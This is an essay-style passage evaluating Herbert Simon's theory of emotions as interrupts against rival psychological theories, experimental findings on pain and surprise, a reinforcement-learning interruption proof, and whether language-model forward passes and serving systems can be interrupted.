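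A near miss on the road shows the appeal of Mandler's view. A car pulls out in front of a cyclist, who brakes, lets it pass and rides on. The interruption lasts three seconds, but the cyclist may keep shaking for ten minutes. Simon knew about the shaking, but his theory is about the interruption. Mandler can also explain why emotions come in degrees, which an interrupt alone doesn't, since a processor either drops its program or carries on. Like Mandler, Alvarado and colleagues attribute these degrees to arousal.

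Mandler's theory requires both arousal and an evaluation, so it isn't undermined by the fact that running upstairs also produces arousal. Long-lasting emotions are harder for his theory to explain. Sloman remarks that defining emotion as an episode of bodily change excludes some of the states common in novels and plays, such as years of jealousy or ambition. Alvarado and colleagues reply that even guilt, which Sloman had offered as an emotion without physiology, comes with measurable stress. But measuring stress during a pang of guilt doesn't show whether it is present in the weeks between pangs.

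Nico Frijda, a Dutch psychologist, based his theory of emotion on what emotions prepare people to do. In his theory, people have concerns, which are states of affairs they want to bring about, keep or avoid, and they unconsciously watch for events that bear on them. Such an event can produce a readiness to act, perhaps to run, hit back or move closer. This readiness is the mark of an emotion, and it tends to take priority over other activity. Interruption is then a common effect of emotion, not its essence. A man already running from a bull when he sees it gaining on him has nothing to break off, but he is certainly afraid. Frijda's theory also separates fear from anger by the actions each prepares, whereas Simon's interrupt is the same in both and only the program that follows differs.

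*Emotions and desires as interrupts*, the modern restatement of Simon's theory, objects in a note that simple learning systems also have readiness for action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. A small program can learn this way to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the pole tips left, the program is ready to push left, and it would be strange to call this an emotion. A follower of Frijda can reply that the readiness must also take priority over something else, and the balancing program has nothing else to do. The reply works, but only because it brings back interruption, the feature Simon started with.

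Beaudoin and Sloman similarly complained that Frijda's theory is really a theory of motivation in general. Frijda himself had written that emotion and motivation are "overlapping concepts" with no sharp line between them. He and Jaap Swagerman built ACRES, a program to try out his ideas. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a critique of ACRES, makes a point on which Frijda, Simon and Sloman could all agree: it is hard to imagine a program that does nothing except be emotional. Emotions arise while a system is busy with some other task.

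Simon proposed one kind of interrupt for all emergencies, whereas *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) proposed five distinct signals. Oatley and Johnson-Laird described the mind as a set of partly independent processors that communicate in two ways. Some messages have content, such as the news that a door has just opened. Others are older and cruder, and, like hormones, have no content but put the whole system into a particular mode. In their theory, emotions depend on these cruder signals, which occur at significant junctures in a plan, typically when its chances of success seem to have changed. A threat to one's safety produces anxiety, and the person stops, looks around and perhaps escapes. Frustration of a plan produces anger, the loss of a major plan produces sadness, and a foul taste produces disgust. Happiness comes when things are going well,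 and it leads the person to continue with the plan. Each mode lasts until another transition occurs, so someone who hears a door open in an empty house stays wary for some time. Oatley and Johnson-Laird left surprise off the list because it can accompany many emotions and may simply mark the abrupt change into one of the five modes, though it should have been the first emotion listed if interruption and emotion were the same thing.

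### Interruptions that are not emotions

A woman is writing a letter when her phone rings. She stops mid-sentence, answers, tells the caller he has the wrong number, and finishes the sentence. The episode passes all six tests, since she learned long ago what the ring means, but she may have felt nothing worth calling an emotion.

Simon has a good answer to this. He connected emotion with needs that are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar, and an ordinary phone call is none of these. The same ring at three in the morning will frighten a mother whose son is out driving. The amended theory correctly distinguishes the two calls by the need each one signals, not by how loud it is.

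The amendment doesn't answer every objection. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that people can replan "coldly" even when the goal is very important. They meant this as an objection to Oatley and Johnson-Laird, but it applies at least as well to Simon. For example, a surgeon closing a wound sees an artery start to bleed. She leaves the wound, clamps the artery and returns, all calmly, although the need was urgent and unexpected. Simon could say that years of practice had made the bleeding familiar, as practice made the road familiar to his cyclist. He may be right, but he offered no way to measure familiarity apart from the person's reaction. If the surgeon's calm is the only evidence that the bleeding was familiar to her, her case can't test the theory.

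The problem is clearer in computers. A disk interrupts the processor to signal that a block of data has arrived, but the amended theory rules this signal out because there is no emergency. It does not rule out the PDP-11/40's response to a signal that its voltage is falling, which comes without warning and is as urgent as any signal the machine receives.

Simon might accept that the minicomputer has a rudimentary emotion, as he came close to doing for EPAM. That would be consistent but unhelpful, because "emotion" was our word for what a frightened dog has and the minicomputer lacks, and we would need a new one. He might instead require that the urgent need belong to the system itself. A dog has a stake in its own survival, while DEC's engineers decided that the PDP-11/40 should treat a loss of power as urgent. That requirement seems sensible, but an interrupt mechanism isn't enough to meet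 it, because two machines could have identical circuits and handlers and differ in whether the need was their own.

The successful reply is to keep to Simon's more cautious wording and claim only that an interrupt system is a component of many emotions. The phone call, the operation and the power failure are all consistent with that claim.

### Emotions that do not interrupt

Even the cautious claim would be too strong if it meant that every emotion involves an interruption. Contentment is the clearest counterexample. When a man digging his garden is happy because the work is going well, his happiness keeps him digging.

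Simon's theory has trouble explaining contentment, even if we call contentment a mood. Oatley and Johnson-Laird point out that "mood" can mean either a tendency to have certain emotions or a mild emotional state that lasts for hours. In the second sense, calling contentment a mood only changes the label. Contentment also can't just be the state of an interrupt system when no need is near its threshold, because a computer with no pending interrupts is in that state too, and so, in a sense, is a dreamless sleeper. Contentment would need some further process that registers how well things are going, and Simon described none. He can still say that contentment has a different mechanism from fear, since he remarked that "emotion" is a label for a mixed bag of phenomena. This may well be true, but then the interrupt theory explains only some emotions.

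Simon's theory handles grief better, at least at first. Although grief lasts for months, people often describe memories that interrupt them again and again. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, analysed such descriptions as perturbances. They argued that attachment to another person builds up a large structure of motives and habits of attention. When that person dies, the structure keeps producing highly insistent motives until the mourner's mind has slowly reorganised itself. Lloyd gives a very good example of Simon's interrupt in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. He was thinking about how to respond to the paper while his one-year-old daughter played with a cabinet door. The thought of losing her brought on a pang of love, and he got no further with the work.

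Grief is more than its pangs, however. A widow absorbed in her accounts for an hour has not stopped grieving. Sloman suggests that long-term emotions exist as dispositions that show themselves only rarely, when something serves as a reminder or other demands on attention subside. The second case is a difficulty for Simon, because grief that comes at night, when the widow has nothing else to think about, has no task to interrupt.

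Simon could reply that grief is a lasting tendency to interrupt, which is present even when there is nothing to interrupt at the moment. I can't think of a case of grief that this clearly fails to fit, but it replaces Simon's theory with Sloman and Croucher's view of emotion as perturbance. One could also deny that grief is an emotion and call it a condition that causes emotions. Psychologists who hold that emotions last at most a few hours have to say something similar. This position is consistent, but it excludes a state that most people would give as a typical emotion.

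Neither version explains why grief hurts. Lloyd raises the familiar complaint that such theories omit conscious experience, which Wright and his co-authors had openly set aside, but he also thinks their theory can go further than they claimed. Pain normally prompts a plan to remove its cause. In grief no plan can bring the person back, so a highly insistent motive meets "a vacuum where a plan should be". Lloyd suggests that this collision is the pain. In terms of the six tests, the signal gets through and the task stops, but no response can meet the need. This would explain why grief keeps returning and why it is hard to describe. It leaves open why the collision should feel like anything, and Lloyd expects traditional critics to ask. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in a *Commentary* on the same paper, welcome its account of intrusive thoughts but object that it reduces grief to a reorganisation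 of the mind and neglects whatever else grief may do for the mourner.

Simon himself admitted that aesthetic feeling was an exception to his theory. Beaudoin has since tried to bring art closer to the theory. He suggests that artists use repetition because it resembles the way insistent thoughts return, and that they capture attention in a similar but controlled way by keeping an expectation alive without satisfying it. This fits a refrain or a delayed final chord, but it is less clear how it would apply to a painting, and Beaudoin gives no test of the idea. Concert listeners also choose to have their attention captured, and they have set other tasks aside for the evening. Music that holds their attention may share something with perturbance, but Simon was right to leave it out because it does not interrupt a task.

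### What each view would require of a machine

The disagreement matters for machines because an interrupt system alone would satisfy only the first of the following views.

| View of emotion | What a machine would need |
|---|---|
| Simon, taken literally: emotion is the interruption mechanism | A system that passes at least the first five tests |
| Perturbance: emotion is a state that emerges | Several independent motives, limited attention, a quick and fallible filter, and control over its own thinking that insistent motives can defeat |
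| IBM's view: emotion is a component | A mechanism that uses arousal and valence to guide attention, memory and learning throughout the system |
| Mandler: interruption leads to arousal, which the person evaluates | A body, or something that does the same work, whose arousal can outlast the interruption, and a way to evaluate what happened |
| Frijda: emotion is readiness for action | Concerns, and a readiness to act on them that takes priority over other activity |
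| Oatley and Johnson-Laird: emotions are distinct modes | Different global signals for different junctures in a plan, including one for success, each of which holds the system in a lasting mode |

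## Tests of the theory in people, robots and reinforcement learning

Psychologists look for Simon's two requirements, noticing and preemption, by disturbing people during a task. They usually measure how much slower or less accurate people become. These measures don't by themselves show that the task was interrupted, because someone who answers a fiftieth of a second late may have dropped the task and resumed it, or may have continued with less attention. Even a clear interruption supports calling the mechanism emotion only if emotion affected the interruption.

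### Pain

*Emotions and desires as interrupts* describes pain as the strongest and most fundamental kind of interrupt, although psychologists don't usually class it as an emotion. Many experimenters have studied whether a task can distract people from pain, rather than whether pain interrupts the task. For instance, they had volunteers hold a hand in cold water while adding numbers, and recorded how long they could stand it. In 1971, Walker gave students painful electric shocks during a demanding movement task. The task didn't increase their tolerance of pain, but the pain made them worse at the task. *Pain Demands Attention* (Eccleston and Crombez, 1999) reviews the experiments that followed this lead and measured how pain affects performance on a task.

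In one experiment, students judged whether a noise had lasted 100 or 200 milliseconds while the experimenters applied painful heat of 46°C for five seconds and told them to ignore it. They couldn't, and the heat interfered most at the beginning. Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues, in *The disruptive nature of pain*, timed the effect more closely. They gave healthy volunteers electric shocks and sounded test tones 100 and 1,500 milliseconds after the pain began and 1,000 milliseconds after it stopped. Performance suffered most on the earliest tone. A steady drain on attention should have affected performance on both tones during the pain about equally, so the result fits an interrupt better.

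Another experiment in the review is relevant to urgency. Students received only mild shocks while they listened to tones, but the experimenters warned half of them that very painful shocks might come at any time. The same mild shocks disrupted the task more for the students who had been warned. How much a signal interrupts therefore depends on what it may mean as well as how strong it is. In a similar experiment, the threatened pain never came, and the threat affected students who tended to imagine the worst about pain the most.

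Simon also guessed that a pressing goal is harder to interrupt. Rats that face a predator become less sensitive to pain, which supports this. Badly wounded soldiers sometimes ask for few painkillers, but they are a less clear example, because Henry Beecher, who reported this, thought that a wound meant something different in battle, where it got the soldier out of the fighting.

Eccleston and Crombez also describe what happens to the interrupted task. A man at a party is listening to a friend's story when he burns his tongue on hot food. He gasps and loses track of the story, but he still wants to hear the end, so his attention switches between his tongue and his friend. If he can't escape the pain, the switching continues, and Eccleston and Crombez suggest redefining chronic pain as "chronic interruption". Experience with pain helps little. In one study, volunteers' skin stopped responding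 to painful heat only after repeated exposure over as many as 100 days, and any unrelated stress immediately brought the response back.

Pain can interrupt people apart from any distress it causes. In a study of patients with muscle and joint pain, 32 per cent had clinically significant problems with attention, and more intense pain predicted worse performance even after the researchers controlled for distress. The warning about painful shocks, however, presumably worked by making students afraid. Their fear seems to have raised the priority of a signal that could interrupt even without fear.

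### Surprise

Surprise is a better test than pain of whether interruption needs emotion, because a surprising event can be harmless. Wessel and Aron (2017), in *On the Globality of Motor Suppression*, propose that any unexpected event, from a deer in the road to a slip of one's own hand, triggers the brain mechanism that people use to stop a movement on purpose. Psychologists study this mechanism by having volunteers start a movement at one signal and cancel it if a second signal follows, as it occasionally does. The mechanism affects more than the movement being stopped. When people stop a hand movement, their leg muscles also become briefly harder to activate.

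Wessel and Aron tested whether surprise has the same broad effect. Their volunteers answered aloud and left one hand idle. A magnetic pulse over the brain area that controls that hand made its muscles twitch, and a smaller twitch indicated stronger suppression. The twitch was smaller 150 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, but not at 175 or 200. The suppression is therefore very brief, though Wessel and Aron did not test how early it begins.

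Gernot Horstmann's finger-tapping study, cited by Wessel and Aron, comes closest to showing preemption. An unexpected sight interrupted the tapping of 78 per cent of participants, 214 milliseconds after it appeared. People can normally keep tapping while attending to something else, so distraction alone is unlikely to have stopped them.

The effect of an unexpected event on movement may be more complicated than a pause. *Involuntary motor responses are elicited* reports that unexpected sounds made the force of people's grip or press alternately rise and fall, and that the earliest reliable change was a rise. A single command to stop would not explain this pattern.

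Surprise also disrupts thought. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, asked 20 volunteers to remember a string of consonants for a few seconds. A sound then played, and a memory test followed 300 milliseconds later. The sound was a familiar tone on 80 per cent of trials and birdsong on the rest. The volunteers answered correctly 77.9 per cent of the time after the tone and 71.4 per cent after birdsong. The drop was smaller in a second group of 20, from 80 to 75.4 per cent. Birdsong reduced accuracy less as it became less surprising.

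The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of the second group. Using a separate task, they identified a component that accompanied successfully stopping a movement, and found that birdsong triggered it too. It was strongest when very surprising birdsong led to an error. Recordings from electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to stop movements, showed a similar pattern in seven patients with Parkinson's disease.

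Wessel and Aron infer that the interruption comes before the shift of attention. Activity in the subthalamic nucleus increases 60 to 70 milliseconds after a surprising sound, while the scalp signals that psychologists associate with a shift of attention start after about 250 milliseconds. Simon's theory puts them in the same order. But these are correlations, and Wessel and Aron accept that a third process could cause both the brain activity and its apparent effects. Another limitation is that people may remember letters by silently repeating them. If so, the birdsong interrupted a kind of speech, and it might not disturb memory for something like a colour.

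The PDP-11/40 saved its place in a program before handling an interrupt. If the theory is right, the brain does this less reliably. The volunteers sometimes forgot the letters, although more than 70 per cent of their answers were still correct.

The experiments support an interrupt system but don't support calling it emotion, because people have little reason to feel strongly about a snatch of birdsong. Simon connected emotion with events that are both unexpected and unfamiliar, and the experiments don't show which of the two matters. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* gives examples that separate them. A strange animal at the zoo is unfamiliar but expected, while your own shirt in the fridge is familiar but unexpected.

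### Noradrenaline as an interrupt signal

Peter Dayan and Angela Yu (2006) proposed that a brief burst of noradrenaline acts as an interrupt in the brain, signalling an unexpected change within the current task. The cells that release noradrenaline are mainly in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure connected to much of the brain, so one burst can affect many processes at once.

They worked this out for an experiment in which an animal watches for a rare target among common distractors. The animal receives unclear evidence bit by bit and uses it to revise the probability that a target is present. In simplified form, the strength of the noradrenaline signal depends on the ratio

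P(target | evidence so far) / P(target)

Suppose that 20 per cent of the images are targets and 80 per cent are distractors, so the initial odds of a target are 1 to 4. If the evidence favours a target by 36 to 1, the odds become 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the animal becomes equally sure that it is looking at a distractor, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. So a target produces a burst, while a distractor produces hardly any response. In the model, the burst may come sooner on some trials than on others because its timing depends on how quickly the evidence builds up.

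The ratio measures how unexpected an event is, not how much it matters. A harmless oddity and a poisonous snake would produce equal bursts if they were equally improbable. In a computer, other programs control which interrupts are accepted, and the brain would need something similar to turn the burst into a measure of urgency.

*Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) tested the idea in people by measuring their pupils, which widen when noradrenaline is released. Listeners heard rapid sequences of tones in which a regular pattern either broke down or emerged from disorder. Both changes were easy to hear, but only the breakdown made the pupils widen. This fits the idea that noradrenaline signals a failed prediction, because a listener who hears random tones has no definite prediction to violate. In a mouse study described by MIT's Picower Institute,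 the locus coeruleus also responded to unexpected events, and its noradrenaline helped the animals learn from surprising outcomes.

Wessel and Aron doubt that noradrenaline causes the interruptions they study. Its effect on the firing of other cells takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, but the idle hand had already become harder to activate after 150 milliseconds. Both theories may still be right if the brain stops an action by a fast route and uses noradrenaline a little later to revise its view of the situation.

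### Does emotion add anything?

Psychologists have tried to test whether emotion interrupts people by showing them emotional pictures during a task. Augst, Kleinsorge and Kunde (2014) use "interruption" to mean any harm that strongly positive or negative material does to performance on an unrelated task. This is much looser than Simon's meaning, which requires the current task to be set aside.

In *The Late Positive Potential Predicts Subsequent Interference with Target Processing*, Weinberg and Hajcak gave 82 students the Emotional Interrupt Task. A picture appeared for one second, a circle or square replaced it for 150 milliseconds, and the picture came back. The students had to identify the shape as fast as they could. They took an average of 474 milliseconds after neutral pictures, 486 after unpleasant ones and 489 after pleasant ones. They were also slightly less accurate after unpleasant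 pictures (94.6 per cent) than after neutral ones (95.7 per cent).

Despite its name, the test does not show an interrupt. The picture appears before the shape, so the students have not yet begun a response that the picture could stop. The brain recordings also suggest there was no abrupt stop. Emotional pictures produced larger signals than neutral ones at several stages, but only a late signal, which peaked almost a second after the picture appeared, predicted slow responses. The students seem to have been slow because they were still absorbed in the picture.

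The pleasant pictures caused as much delay as the unpleasant ones, which a theory about emergencies does not easily explain. People found both sets exciting. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* can account for this by counting desire as an interrupt, as when a shopper sees a favourite chocolate and forgets what they came for. But that interrupt signals an opportunity, while nearly all of Simon's examples involved danger or need.

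A more recent experiment used a task that was already in progress. Boston University's *Negative distractions disrupt ongoing task performance* (2025) describes how Michael Esterman and his colleagues had two groups of about 60 people concentrate on a visual task for ten minutes without a break, while pictures faded in and out behind it. People had to identify particular numbers, and the pictures were positive, negative or neutral, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Watch this … but stay calm*. The upsetting pictures disrupted performance most and also left people in a worse mood. The pictures appeared gradually, so a sudden flash can't explain the effect. This is the best evidence here that unpleasant content can itself disrupt a task, though it shows only that people performed worse, not that they dropped the task.

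Other experiments limit that power:

- In *Retro-Active Emotion*, an irrelevant picture made people worse at recalling something they had just seen, but a negative picture did no more harm than a neutral one.
- In *Delayed reconfiguration of a non-emotional task set*, emotional faces slowed people who were switching between two tasks, but only if emotion was relevant to one of the tasks.
- In *Stop feeling*, negative pictures slowed people's responses, except on trials that came straight after a signal to stop.

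The results fit better with a filter whose settings depend on what a person is doing and has just done than with an alarm that simply reacts to emotional content, because such an alarm would have worked in all of these conditions. Emotion can affect how easily a signal gets through the filter, but signals without emotional content can get through too.

### Robots with anger and fear

A robot's builder can remove its interrupt mechanism and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person. Raïevsky and Michaud (2008), in *Improving Situated Agents Adaptability Using Interruption Theory of Emotions*, gave simulated agents a model of anger and fear and had them forage as a group. The model compares what an agent is doing with what it intends to do. The two differ when, for example, an agent intends to carry food home but keeps swerving to avoid others. A mismatch is a sign that the agent's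 usual way of making decisions no longer suits its situation.

This method doesn't depend on the environment or task, so the designer doesn't have to list every emergency in advance. Alvarado and colleagues wanted a general mechanism for emotion for a similar reason. The groups of agents with the model adapted better and improved on several measures of performance at once. They would have foraged just as well if the programmers had called the two signals A and B instead of "anger" and "fear".

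Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam (2001), in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, asked when a robot should reconsider its current behaviour. Their robot learned by reinforcement which behaviour to use in which circumstances. A robot that reconsiders at every moment gives no behaviour time to work and learns little from each tiny step, but one that reconsiders too seldom keeps going after its situation has changed. Gadanho and Hallam used a model of emotions to detect important events and prompt a new decision. The robot learned more efficiently with this model than with more conventional methods.

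The experiment shows that reconsidering at the right moments is useful. To show that emotion was responsible, Gadanho and Hallam would have needed their emotion-based detector to beat an equally well-designed event detector that had nothing to do with emotion, and it is hard to say how the two would differ inside a program.

### A proof that interrupting can't hurt

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, contains a general result about when to interrupt. The result concerns an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards, which may be negative. The agent follows options, which are courses of action that last many steps, such as walking to the station. Each option has one rule for choosing steps and another for when to end. When one option ends, the agent's policy chooses the next. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 may make later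 rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent is in state *s*, part of the way through option *o*. Two quantities matter:

Q(s, o) = the expected total reward if the agent continues *o* to its ordinary end and then follows its policy

V(s) = the expected total reward if the agent lets its policy choose a new option now

Sutton, Precup and Singh add one rule, that the agent may stop option *o* whenever

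Q(s, o) < V(s)

If V′(s) is the expected total reward with this rule, then

V′(s) ≥ V(s) for every state *s*

The inequality is strict for any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only once. The agent follows its old policy until it interrupts, then exchanges a future worth Q(s, o) for one worth V(s), which is more. If it never interrupts, its total is unchanged. One interruption therefore can't lower the expected total. An agent allowed two interruptions follows its old policy after the first, with one interruption left, which is worth at least as much as the old policy alone. The same argument works for any larger number. At least one step passes between interruptions, so with discounting, anything that happens after a very large number of them has almost no effect on the total. The result therefore holds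 without a limit on the number of interruptions.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that crosses a map by heading for one landmark after another. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing the next, and 474 when it could turn early.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows the calculation. A robot carries samples from a store to a laboratory, and each step costs it 1. Every trip ends, so we can leave out discounting. The front corridor takes 10 steps, but on one trip in ten a door near the far end is shut, and the robot waits 20 steps for it to open. The average is

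0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 steps

The back corridor always takes 14 steps, so the policy chooses the front. After 4 steps, the robot passes a point from which it can see the door. A side passage there leads to the back corridor, and the laboratory is 12 steps away by that route. If the door is shut, then

Q(door shut, front corridor) = −(6 + 20) = −26

V(door shut) = −12

The robot should interrupt its trip down the front corridor, because −26 is less than −12. The journey then takes 16 steps instead of 30. If the door is open, a new choice would select the front corridor again, and the robot carries on. The average trip now takes

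0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 16 = 10.6 steps

The value of starting from the store has risen from −12 to −10.6, although the robot has learned no new route.

Simon's theory lacks a measure of urgency. The difference V(s) − Q(s, o), which is what the agent expects to lose by carrying on, would supply one. For the robot at the shut door, the difference is 14 steps. The proof gives a good reason to build agents that can drop a task, but it applies equally to agents with and without emotions.

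### The costs that the proof leaves out

The rule assumes that the agent can check its situation at every step without losing any time. Suppose the robot has to stop for 2 steps on every trip to point its camera at the door. The average trip then takes 12.6 steps, more than the 12 it took without looking. Looking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.4 steps. If the door were shut on one trip in a hundred, the limit would be 0.14 steps. When emergencies are rare, checking has to be very quick, because the agent spends time on it every trip and benefits on only a few.

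Switching is free in the proof too. If the robot needs *d* steps to turn round and plan its new route, it should interrupt only when

Q(s, o) < V(s) − d

At the shut door, interrupting therefore helps as long as *d* is less than 14. A surprise sets people back in this way when it makes them forget what they were holding in mind. An agent can also switch too often. If two routes are about equally good and its estimates fluctuate, it may keep turning back, and each turn adds another *d* steps.

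The most serious assumption is that the agent knows the true values of Q and V. An agent that overrates whatever is new will abandon tasks it should have finished. Better estimates take more computation, which is why Beaudoin and Sloman's nursemaid relied on a rough measure of insistence. The proof defines which signals a perfect filter would let through, but it doesn't provide a way for an agent with limited time to build one.

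## Can a forward pass, or a chain of them, be interrupted?

A forward pass starts with its complete input. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers, often a few dozen, revises those lists in sequence. No layer is connected to the keyboard, the clock or the scaffold. If a user types "stop" while layer 20 of 36 is running, layer 21 receives the same numbers it would have received anyway.

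A forward pass also has no other program to switch to, because it only computes one set of probabilities. Simon's walker could break off his walk because he had other programs, such as running for cover. Some networks send different tokens through different components, but the input alone determines the route. By this argument, a pass fails the tests for noticing and for preemption. The engineering papers on these systems don't use Simon's theory, so this comparison and the ones that follow are inferences from his criteria.

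Even looped language models, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token, can't take in new information between rounds. The main model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) runs a block of 24 layers four times, but the tokens enter only once, and each later round works on the numbers left by the previous round.

### Stopping early

A looped model may stop after fewer rounds than it is allowed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes how the developers of one such family, Ouro, trained a small component called a gate to decide when. Suppose Lₜ is the model's error in predicting the next token after round *t*. The improvement from the latest round is

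I = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ)

and training pushes the gate's probability of continuing towards

w = σ(50(I − 0.005))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the latest round reduced the error by 0.1, w is 0.99 and the gate learns to continue. If it achieved nothing, w is 0.44 and the gate learns to lean slightly towards stopping. This is close to Simon's satisficing, because the computation ends when its result is good enough.

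Engineers have tried the same thing with ordinary models. In early exit, a pass stops at a middle layer once the prediction is confident enough. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated the largest share of layers that six models could skip. They used an idealised rule that stops when the middle layer's result is close enough to the final layer's. A real system could not apply this rule because it would not know the final layer's result in advance. Even when accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five percentage points, four of the six models could skip less than 1 per cent of their layers on tests of both general knowledge and school mathematics. The oldest model, Llama2-7B, could skip 4.7 and 2.1 per cent respectively.

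Other methods skip layers in the middle of the stack, and *River-LLM* (2026) classes them as early exit too. SkipDecode, for example, skips layers according to a preset computing budget, which resembles Simon's impatience. Early exit and layer skipping are both forms of goal termination. They deliver the next token sooner, and the model then continues the same task.

### Suspending a pass

Serving software, which runs many people's requests on the same chips, comes much closer to a real interrupt. It has to schedule both prefill, which processes a request's whole input and fills its cache, and decoding, which then adds one token per pass. The prefill for a long document can delay everyone else's requests.

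The usual ways to interrupt a language model work between forward passes. According to the *Optimization and Tuning* guide for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, vLLM can preempt a request when memory for caches runs short. It gives the space to other requests and recomputes the lost cache later. This interrupts the request before its reply is finished, but no pass stops halfway.

By default, vLLM also splits long inputs into chunks. An input of 32,768 tokens in chunks of 4,096 takes eight passes instead of one. Each pass still runs to its end, but the software can switch to other work at the seven boundaries between them.

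Small chunks are expensive because the chip has to load the network's weights again for each one. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PipeAxes*, give a formula for the extra computing time when software splits N tokens into k equal chunks:

extra time = (k − 1) / (1 + N/n)

Here n is the number of tokens at which the fixed time for a pass, mostly spent loading weights, equals the time spent processing the tokens. For the part of a Qwen model tested on one chip, n was 966. Splitting 4,096 tokens into eight chunks therefore adds 7/(1 + 4.24) = 1.34, or 134 per cent, to the total time. With 32 chunks the work took 1.2 seconds instead of 174 milliseconds. This extra time is one of the things the proof about interrupting left out.

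Newer systems avoid most of the delay by suspending a pass partway through. In *FlowPrefill*, Hsieh, Zong and colleagues (2026) placed a check after each of five main operations in every layer. When a more urgent request arrives, the scheduler sets a flag. Once the current operation finishes, the software detects the flag, suspends the pass and starts the urgent request. Afterwards, the first pass continues from where it stopped. Urgent requests waited at most 4.5 milliseconds for the chip, and their average wait was about a quarter of what it was when the software checked only between layers.

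This system also has an explicit measure of urgency. Each request has a deadline for its first token, from which the scheduler calculates

slack = deadline − current time − predicted processing time

The priority is 1/deadline if the slack is positive and −1/deadline if it is negative. In one set of tests, the limit was 6 seconds for summarising a document and 0.25 seconds for a chat message. Suppose a document that needs 3 seconds arrives at time 0, and a chat message that needs 0.05 seconds arrives at time 1. The message's deadline is 1.25, so its slack is 0.2 and its priority is 0.8. The document's slack is 2 and its priority is 0.17, so the scheduler suspends the document. If the message needed 0.3 seconds, it would miss its deadline, so its priority would be −0.8 and the document would continue. Simon's drives had no such rule, so an animal would stop digging to look for water even if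 it could no longer reach any in time.

Guo and colleagues instead pause a prefill after a few layers. While other requests run, the software keeps two tables of intermediate numbers, which together take up to 80 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens. These tables serve the same purpose as the registers the PDP-11/40 saved. In one mixed workload, 95 per cent of short requests received their first token within about half a second, compared with 130 seconds under standard vLLM. The new system also compresses data sent between chips, so the pauses may not account for the whole difference.

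A forward pass can therefore be interrupted in the same sense as the file copy on the PDP-11/40. The system that Hsieh and colleagues built passes the first five tests and fails only the test for learning. It has a task under way, a scheduler that registers new arrivals, a measure of urgency, preemption, and an exact return to the old task.

But this interrupt system belongs to the server, and the urgent need was usually another customer's. The suspended pass resumes with the same numbers, so the pause only delays its result. Suppose the agent copying photographs to a failing drive is in the middle of a long prefill when the user's warning arrives. Suspending the pass would help only if the software then abandoned it and started a new one with the warning in its input. The method doesn't rule this out, but the warning would still have to enter at the beginning of a pass.

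### How long is a pass?

Simon's theory allows an interrupt to wait until the current elementary step ends, so an uninterruptible forward pass is a problem only if it lasts too long. Simon treated about 100 milliseconds as the indivisible unit of time in human thinking, and the PDP-11/40 computer normally finished an instruction before it started an interrupt handler.

Yakushev and colleagues measured how fast three models generated a single stream of text on one H200 chip. Each token took one forward pass because they did not use speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass. Dividing 1,000 milliseconds by the number of tokens per second therefore gives the time per pass.

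| Model | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per pass | Passes in 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 106 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Four to ten complete forward passes fit into one of Simon's steps. A long conversation doesn't necessarily change that number much. In a separate timing test, a pass took 10.5 milliseconds with little in the cache and 11.0 milliseconds with 8,700 tokens in it.

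Prefill is slower. Yakushev and colleagues found that a 4,096-token input took about 135 to 180 milliseconds in their faster configurations, and Hsieh and colleagues report that a single long input can occupy a chip for hundreds of milliseconds. An agent that has just received a long document may therefore be impossible to interrupt for longer than one of Simon's steps, unless the software splits or suspends the pass.

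The comparison is only about time. In Simon's theory, what happens in a tenth of a second affects about seven chunks of memory, whereas a pass can draw on thousands of tokens at once. The figures also depend on the hardware, and the same model on a much slower chip might need a second per pass. Whether a pass takes too long depends on how soon the agent has to respond. A gap of 23 milliseconds would be far too long for the PDP-11/40's power warning, which left two milliseconds to act, but it makes no practical difference to a person who types "stop". For needs on a human timescale, the relevant question is whether the generation loop, which runs hundreds or thousands of successive passes, can be interrupted.

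### "Wait"

The text can change course at each new token, without any outside event. If the next token is "Wait", a check or a correction often follows.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) contains a good example from a reasoning trace on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model had just concluded that an equation had no solution. It next wrote that this contradicted Hensel's lemma, a theorem that guarantees a solution in such cases. It then wrote "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" and began looking for the mistake. Its final answer was 134, but the correct answer was 110.

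This resembles Simon's third class of need, in which the alarm comes from memory. Nothing in the outside world had changed, but the partial result triggered the recall of a theorem from the model's training, and the conflict between the two stopped the derivation.

This differs from Simon's interruptions in two important ways. Simon's classes all cover real-time needs, but dealing with the contradiction ten lines later would only have wasted some tokens. The change also served the same overall goal, which an interruption by hunger or fear usually does not. The model set aside an unfinished subroutine but kept working on the task at the top of the hierarchy.

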